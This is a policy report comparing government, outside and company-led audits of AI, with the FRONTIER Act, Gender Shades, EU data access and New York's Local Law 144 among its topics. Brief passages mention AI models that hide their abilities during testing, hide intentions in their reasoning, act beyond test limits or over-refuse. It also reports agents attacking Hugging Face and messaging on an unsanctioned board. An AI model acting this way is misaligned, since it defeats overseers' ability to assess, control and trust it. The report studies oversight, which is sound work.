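The FRONTIER Act would give the US government a more direct power than it has now, the power to issue emergency orders. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

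The bill includes protections against misuse of this power. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the audit rules, and wilful violations would be crimes. Ten million dollars is more than twice the daily revenue of a developer with the minimum revenue for the bill's top tier.

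The word "imminent" limits the power. If an examiner found that Velmar's next model would probably be able to disable an electrical grid after another six months of training, the Secretary might struggle to show that the danger was imminent. The bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let the government act earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO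 names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block releases, internal use and training runs that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards, in order to control the pace of development. In the investment newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train. Developers would have a reason to improve their safeguards, since that would let them continue. However, the agency would need reliable tests of both capability and safeguards, and a model that hid its abilities could be assessed as below the threshold.

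Companies disagree about how far such powers should go, and Anthropic's own proposals have varied. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for government power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares that plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and contrasts it with an OpenAI proposal whose evaluator could not block a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential Anthropic draft would have allowed blocking only above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The November essay's "unacceptable risk" standard is broader but much vaguer, and lawmakers would have to define it before any examiner could apply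 it consistently.

An official who has to decide within days whether to halt an AI product worth billions needs government examiners who can tell whether a private auditor's report is right. Without them, the official could still act on the report, but would have to choose between trusting the auditor and doing nothing.

### Whether governments have the capacity

The main objection is that governments cannot find enough skilled people or work fast enough. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for about 320 people on the same assumptions.

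Government pay makes it harder to recruit examiners. The main US civil-service scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Governments can partly solve this with special pay scales, secondments and fees from developers. Stein and colleagues suggest funding examiners with a mix of these fees and public money. Even OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

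More money would not immediately solve the problem of speed. Suppose an agency has three teams that each need six weeks to examine a model. Together they can examine 26 models a year. If developers submit 39, the agency will fall behind by 13 in the first year, and the consequences will depend on the rule for missed deadlines.

If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, a third of the models will reach the public unexamined. Developers would also have an incentive to submit models at busy times or answer questions slowly. If developers must instead wait for a decision, the backlog will grow to six months of work by the end of the year, delaying safe and useful models as well as dangerous ones. An agency that was short of staff or under political pressure could also block a model by doing nothing.

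In the US, a company may generally start a clinical trial of a new drug 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the decision is late. An AI regulator could likewise let minor updates proceed if the deadline passes without an objection, but require approval for models that cross a dangerous capability threshold. The review period should start only when the developer has supplied everything the examiner needs.

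Private auditing would not remove the shortage of people, because private auditors and government agencies recruit from the same small pool of specialists in model testing, security and dangerous technologies. Private auditors' higher salaries might attract some people who would otherwise work for developers, which could enlarge the pool somewhat. But a private market would also need more people if several firms built their own versions of the same tests.

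A government that licenses private auditors still needs to hire experts to judge their work. The shortage of experts is therefore a stronger argument for reserving public examiners for the most dangerous tests than for leaving those tests to private auditors.

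## The case for outside researchers who audit without permission

Academics, journalists and campaign groups don't need a contract or a government licence to test an AI product that they can use or buy. ProPublica's study of COMPAS, for example, relied on public records, and Northpointe had no say in it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, in fields from tenant screening to child welfare. Outside audits have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns.

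### Choosing the question and publishing the answer

A hired auditor examines what the contract covers. Norvale's auditor, for example, left out the module that scores video interviews. A group representing people who stammer could study that module anyway, perhaps by asking jobseekers to share their recordings and results.

Companies pay most attention to customers and regulators, who can cost them money. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. Its developers naturally put the police first, but residents of the areas where police use it may want something different. Those residents aren't customers, so even a careful internal audit can overlook their complaints. Community groups are more likely to hear them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by researchers and civil society vital to a European system of AI auditing.

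Government examiners can overlook a question too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues it did not measure differences between demographic groups until outsiders published the Gender Shades study. NIST then found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. It had the skill to find this earlier, since it was already running the tests.

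Outsiders can also publish without the company's approval. By contrast, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, handled the publicity for an audit it commissioned and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. Outsiders can also check later whether a company has kept its word. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

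But outsiders have their own interests. Raji and colleagues warn that academics may prefer novel questions to those that matter most to communities, and would therefore extend access to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well. A campaign group or newspaper, in turn, may prefer a dramatic finding to a dull one. Publishing the data also lets others look for mistakes, as they did with ProPublica's data.

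### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

The best evidence that outsiders can change products comes from two studies of software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that two existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). Software could do well on such photographs and still fail often on darker skin. They therefore compiled a more balanced set of photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

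In May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, using the same access as any developer. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.2%, but the rates for its best and worst groups differed by 20.8 percentage points.

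Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the company privately before they publish. They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. The companies had time to respond but could not stop publication.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, as they describe in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. By then the three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, IBM 66 days after it received the results and the other two after about 190 days. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

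| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The companies named in the study improved most where it had found their worst results, with error rates for darker-skinned women falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018 and none of the lighter-skinned men, which suggests that the named companies' gains were not just part of a general improvement in such software. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Naming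 several rivals together may have added to the pressure, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

Other explanations are possible. Nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Two companies are also a very small comparison group, and Raji and Buolamwini did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. The named companies may already have been working on new versions. They also received a private warning that the others did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of public embarrassment from the effect of learning about the fault. Kairos knew about the study and appeared to take it seriously, yet its gap was still large, which suggests that awareness alone was not enough, although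 Kairos was also much smaller and may have needed longer.

Public naming probably sped up the repair of this fault, but the two studies are much weaker evidence that it makes a company's products fairer in general. The differences NIST found in 2019 concerned another task, recognising whether two photographs show the same person, and a company can fix faults in one task without fixing them in the other.

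### Legal threats and safe harbours

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only ordinary developer access. Other researchers may have to break a product's terms of service, which often forbid fake accounts, automated data collection or attempts to get past safeguards. In the US, they have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account.

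Raji and colleagues list several cases of legal pressure. Researchers at New York University studying Facebook's advertising received an order to stop. Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, with legal action. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Such a threat can end a project even if it would fail in court, because few research groups can afford a legal defence.

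*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for that testing. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue them could still close their accounts.

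If a researcher asks Velmar's chatbot 500 questions about breaking into networks to see which ones it answers, this may look exactly like an attack to Velmar's monitoring staff. The researcher's protection therefore depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that this decision should not be "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. Otherwise a company could say that any embarrassing study was done in bad faith. An independent reviewer would be fairer, but would have to decide quickly, because real attackers would also claim to be researchers. Even when a company voluntarily commits to protecting good-faith research, researchers can still face action from prosecutors and from companies that have made no such commitment.

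Raji and colleagues suggest professional standards that would set the limits of outside auditors' legal liability. Auditors who sold a company's information to competitors or failed to protect its data could lose their credentials. Companies would have less to fear from careless auditors, but researchers would once again need someone's approval. Accreditation would therefore be more useful as a route to confidential data than as a condition for testing a public product.

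People who are not researchers can also report faults. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for complaints about algorithms, similar to the US drug regulator's database of side effects. Regulators could use repeated complaints to decide what to investigate, and pay outside auditors to look into them. But the people most affected may be the least likely to complain. Residents of low-income and minority areas, for instance, report fewer street problems to city hotlines. The number of complaints therefore doesn't show how common a problem is.

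### Access to company data under EU law

Legal protection does not give researchers data, and companies can withdraw data they share voluntarily. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to share data with researchers and undergo annual audits. These requirements apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. Companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

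Article 40 of the Act provides two routes. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users, they must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data from the company on their behalf. Most applications go to Ireland's regulator, because most of the companies have their EU base there. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guidance, lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

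- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need the data they request
- study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do about them
- publish their results free of charge

A reporter at an ordinary newspaper would fail the first condition, however good the investigation.

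The route to internal data opened in October 2025, 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week, according to its article *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It wanted to know how many people read Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and then never visit a website. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

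Regulators had still not approved any application by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns, 2026). Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. Some caution is reasonable, since the data may reveal a lot about users. But after more than ten months without an approval, the right to internal data had produced no audits.

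Public data has been only slightly easier to get. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. The European Commission has begun to enforce the duty to provide this data, opening several proceedings and fining X.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, because it can search the web. From January 2027, Article 40 will therefore cover it too, and researchers will be able to request data such as how it selects and ranks sources. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled how far the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. They argue that the Act could still apply to these conversations, because OpenAI must also assess risks from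 systems related to its search service.

### Disputed results, moving targets and unreleased systems

A company can dispute an outsider's findings using information the outsider lacks. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Both figures can be correct, and which one matters depends on whether IBM's customers ignore less confident answers, which outsiders can't easily find out.

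Products also change while outsiders are studying them. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch found that Google's AI Overviews named the wrong German chancellor. By the time it applied for data in October, summaries on political topics had become less common. AlgorithmWatch had helped file a complaint, but it could not tell whether Google had made the change in response or for another reason. If an application for data takes a year, the results may describe a product that no longer exists.

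Outside researchers also struggle with money because they have no client to pay for their work. Cost limited the TikTok study of ads shown to minors, for example. To get internal data under Article 40, applicants must also prepare a data protection assessment and meet international security standards. A large university can usually manage this, but a small community group often can't, even though its closeness to the people affected is one of the main reasons to involve outsiders.

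The most serious limit is that outsiders can usually test only what the public can already use. An audit of a hiring tool may come too late for the first applicants but still protect many later ones, whereas the first misuse of a model that can help someone attack a power grid could be a catastrophe. Outsiders also cannot test the less restricted version that Velmar's engineers use inside the company, or even be sure that it exists.

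## The case for company-led audits

Velmar's staff can test the unreleased model, which outside researchers cannot access, even while it is still being trained. If they find a fault, they can retrain, restrict or abandon the model before anyone outside the company uses it. Supporters of company-led audits therefore want developers to do most of the auditing themselves and to invite outsiders where the company lacks skill or credibility.

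*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written mostly by people who worked at Google, points out that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, and usually after the product has affected people. Employees can also inspect training data and earlier versions, which helps them find the causes of problems. Suppose Velmar's model begins helping with break-ins after a training run in March. An outsider who tests the finished model can discover the problem but not its cause. An employee can compare the versions from before and after the run, find the data responsible and remove it.

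Employees can also describe a dangerous finding in full to the colleagues who must fix it. Sharing the same details with outsiders creates more places from which the information could be stolen. Outside testing has other risks too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests at two testing partners.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues' framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting artifacts, testing and reflection. The audit criteria are the company's own published AI principles. They illustrate the framework with an imaginary consulting firm that has two projects. One is a smile detector that triggers a photo booth's camera, and the other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

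In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, and do little work on the system itself. The worst result in the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, whereas a mistake by the screening tool could separate a family or lead to a child's death.

The auditors then identify who built each part of the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. This reveals that the photo booth may exclude autistic people, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

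Artifacts are the documents that a project should have produced, such as a description of the training data. For the smile detector, this description shows that 77.8% of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, internal auditors can sometimes order the engineers to write it, which few outside auditors have the power to do.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to cause the failures on their list and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find that the smile detector works less well for some groups. For the screening tool, they vary the family profiles to check whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse.

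Finally, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied photographs and let customers choose whether to use it. It might cancel the screening tool.

Both projects are invented, so they show how such an audit would run but not how many faults it would catch. Raji and colleagues also leave the hardest judgement to the company by setting no threshold for how equally a system must perform across groups. A company with vague principles can pass its own audit easily. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management".

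### Reporting to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses a model common in banking to explain how internal audit differs from a safety team. The model divides responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line builds the product and manages its risks. The second, which would include most safety teams, advises and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in building the product and reports to the board instead of senior management.

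At Velmar, the safety team might report that a new model broke into 44 of the 50 practice networks, just within the company's limit of 45. An internal auditor would check whether the board should believe that number. If the safety team had given the model only one try at each network, the auditor would tell the board that the model could probably break into more than 44.

Boards need this help because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Internal auditors could have given the directors a second source of information and given worried employees someone to approach outside the management chain, though Schuett does not claim that they would have prevented the crisis.

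Schuett thought, based on public information, that the leading developers had no internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance as a whole. One arrangement they consider is an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, so that employees handle the most sensitive material. They also argue that some subjects need auditing more often than others. Major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases at once. That may be often enough for a company's decision-making rules, which change slowly, but not for its defences against misuse.

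Internal auditors can still fail. Schuett warns that senior managers may gain control over them, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders might never have learned of the gap without the company's disclosure, but the company did not find it quickly even with full access to its own systems.

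A company that audits itself can also change the criteria. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may meet the old description but concludes that they do not meet the new one. There may be good reasons for the change, but an auditor who checks only against the current policy would not question it.

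### Three uses for outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main US frontier developers, regards outside assessment as a supplement to internal work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessments.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's assessment. They might repeat Velmar's tests, ask whether the practice networks resemble real ones, or examine whether the results justify a release. Each method has limits. For example, an assessor who reviews a test's design without running the test cannot discover that staff ran it incorrectly.

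The second use of outsiders is to make the evidence more robust. They choose their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, and may find problems that the developer never thought to look for. The third is to supplement the developer's own assessment with specialist help. For example, a biologist might design a test that Velmar's staff could not. This improves the test but adds little independence, since the biologist is working for Velmar.

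The Frontier Model Forum lets developers decide when to invite assessors and how much they may examine, and recommends giving assessors only the information they need. Its advice helps show what developers will accept, but the public may need more.

### What invited reviewers have found

Developers have invited outside testers since at least 2023, when METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude models, as Schuett notes. In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its safety tests for the two gpt-oss models before it released their weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic also invited METR to examine its reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR wrote *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the second of which covers a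 later model.

| Review | Who chose the scope | What the reviewers saw | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI | A draft paper and unpublished details of the tests | A summary of the advice and OpenAI's response |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests, 2025 | Each company, for its own tests | The other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Both companies' findings |
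| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Anthropic | The unredacted report, an internal review and written answers; one employee interview | METR's review |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Anthropic | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Two versions of METR's review |

The gpt-oss review took place before the release, when it could do the most good, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI had trained the model to be dangerous to see what an attacker could achieve, and it asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang whether its method was sound. The reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI decided which advice to take. According to its model card, it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that they considered most urgent.

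In the mutual tests, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, and neither examined how the other made decisions.

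METR's 2025 review is the clearest evidence that an invited outsider can correct a company's account of itself. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that its answer might be wrong and revised its report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed to interview only one.

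In the 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review came too late to inform the release, although the chance to act before release is one of the main arguments for company-led audits. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and METR hopes to end such vetoes.

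The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of the company. But it requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and has redactions that prevent outside experts from judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model can automate AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the trust had not demanded one by August.

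The most recent example is METR's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, though the attack had at first seemed to involve only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI published its own report alongside METR's findings. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress later asked Anthropic whether it would publish in full METR's findings on three of Anthropic's own incidents. They had to ask because the public has no right to see the results of a review that a company invites.

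### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes self-assessment the normal procedure for many high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits | The provider |
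| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The outside body required by the law on that product |

Norvale's hiring tool falls in the first group. Norvale would check its own quality management and technical documents, and confirm that it had developed the tool as those documents describe. It would then sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company would have to check its work unless authorities later demanded the documents. Authorities could fine Norvale if it had broken the rules.

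The lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least initially, partly because few outside bodies had experience with AI. This avoids a queue for scarce assessors, but it relies on companies recognising their own mistakes. Norvale's engineers had never asked who tends to have gaps in employment, so they might well have declared the tool compliant in good faith.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

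### Customers, insurers and AIUC-1

Companies may also seek audits because customers want them. The hospital group could refuse to buy Norvale's tool unless it has been audited. AI developers already use security certificates to reassure business customers. Insurers also want audits because they pay if something goes wrong, and they can offer audited companies better terms.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines these incentives. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. To get a certificate, a company must have an outside auditor check its controls and let testers try to make the agent fail. Testers repeat these tests at least every three months, and insurers can use the results to price their policies. An insurer that must pay for failures has good reason to want strict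 tests, although a business that sells both certificates and insurance also needs customers.

In theory, this pressure could push even companies with something to hide to get audited, but only if buyers have alternatives. If every sound hiring tool had a certificate, buyers would suspect any tool without one. But if Velmar has the most capable model, many customers will buy it unaudited. Customers also worry mainly about harm to themselves, such as leaked data. And a company can choose to certify only its safest product.

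Insurers may also have too little incentive to encourage audits. Suppose an audit would reduce the yearly chance that Velmar causes a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected damage would fall by $9 million a year. But if Velmar's policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer's expected costs would fall by only $45,000, so it would have little reason to offer a discount large enough to pay for a thorough audit. The model that Velmar uses only internally has no customers who could ask for an audit.

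## The case against relying on audits, and the record of audits required by law

Supporters of AI audits disagree about who should conduct them, but they all expect audits to do some good. Some critics think audits reassure people without protecting them. Others think audits may be useful one day, but that legislators are requiring them too early and in ways that favour large companies. New York City and the EU have both required audits since 2023, so there is now some experience to test these doubts against.

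### Reassurance without protection

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the classic version of the first argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the 1980s, Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge whether a hospital gave good care, so they checked whether it had a system for managing quality, and hospitals learned to produce the records auditors wanted. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". They make people feel that someone is in control, whether or not the service improves. When an audited organisation fails, the usual response is to demand more audits, so failures rarely discredit auditing.

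Velmar's auditor might confirm that the company has a risk committee, that the committee met twelve times last year and that it approved every release. All of this could be true even if no member had ever read a test result. Velmar might also move staff from testing models to writing minutes, because the auditor asks for minutes.

An audit can become a ritual without anyone being dishonest, but audit-washing is more deliberate. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as powerful interests using audits to create the impression of accountability without the reality. This can leave people worse off than no audit would. If the hospital group skips its own tests of Norvale's tool because it trusts a certificate from a weak audit, nobody has tested the tool properly.

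Supporters could better answer this criticism by showing that auditors tell their clients about serious problems and that companies change as a result. Counting audits or passes doesn't answer it, since audits that were only a ritual would also produce plenty of both.

### Too early and too costly

Many business groups oppose compulsory audits, at least for now. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists their objections. The employers' group HRPA argued that there were no mature, accepted standards for judging whether an AI system is fair, and that audits might deepen mistrust of such systems. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits an immature way to detect bias. The Business Roundtable wanted industry to assess itself. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for issues such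 as pre-release testing, though it has since endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement.

Nonnecke (2024), in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, warns that bad early audits could also set inappropriate precedents while people are still working out what words such as "trustworthiness" mean. US government researchers have identified more than 50 types of bias in AI, so two auditors who both say they tested for "bias" may have tested for quite different types. Correcting one type may also create another.

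The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $300,000 audit would take 15% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $2 million, but only 0.015% from one that brings in $2 billion. Others told the NTIA that audits are cheap compared with the cost of developing AI, and that lighter audits for smaller companies would help. The agency concluded that governments could manage the costs and should require independent evaluations where the risk warrants them.

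Uneven costs also lead to the political objection that rules only the richest developers can afford would protect them from competition, whatever their motives for supporting the rules. When Amodei proposed compulsory testing and auditing in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that leading companies were shaping regulation to suit themselves.

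Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules would apply only to large developers, and the EU's platform audits apply only to the largest services. New York's law covers much smaller organisations, though it lets employers share the cost of one audit by pooling their data. Pooling can hide what happens at each employer.

### New York City's Local Law 144

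Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year for certain hiring and promotion tools. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing the ratio, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws. Legislators hoped that publicity would steer jobseekers and employers towards fairer tools.

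*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two New York hospitals buy Norvale's tool. One gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and references 33%, so it doesn't need one. The software is identical, applicants can't see the weights, and each hospital decides for itself whether the law applies.

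In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates might differ for other kinds of work.

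The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

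#### Which audits employers publish

Nearly all the results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

Employers have a reason to behave this way, because publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city can impose it only if it notices the violation.

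Such decisions can badly distort the public record. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and 60 have a ratio below 0.80. If employers publish all 40 good results but only three of the 60 poor ones, the public will see 43 audits, and 7% of them will show a poor result.

Some employers do publish unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit reports many ratios, and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. But these audits came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and nobody knows what the unpublished audits contain.

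#### Poor audits and weak enforcement

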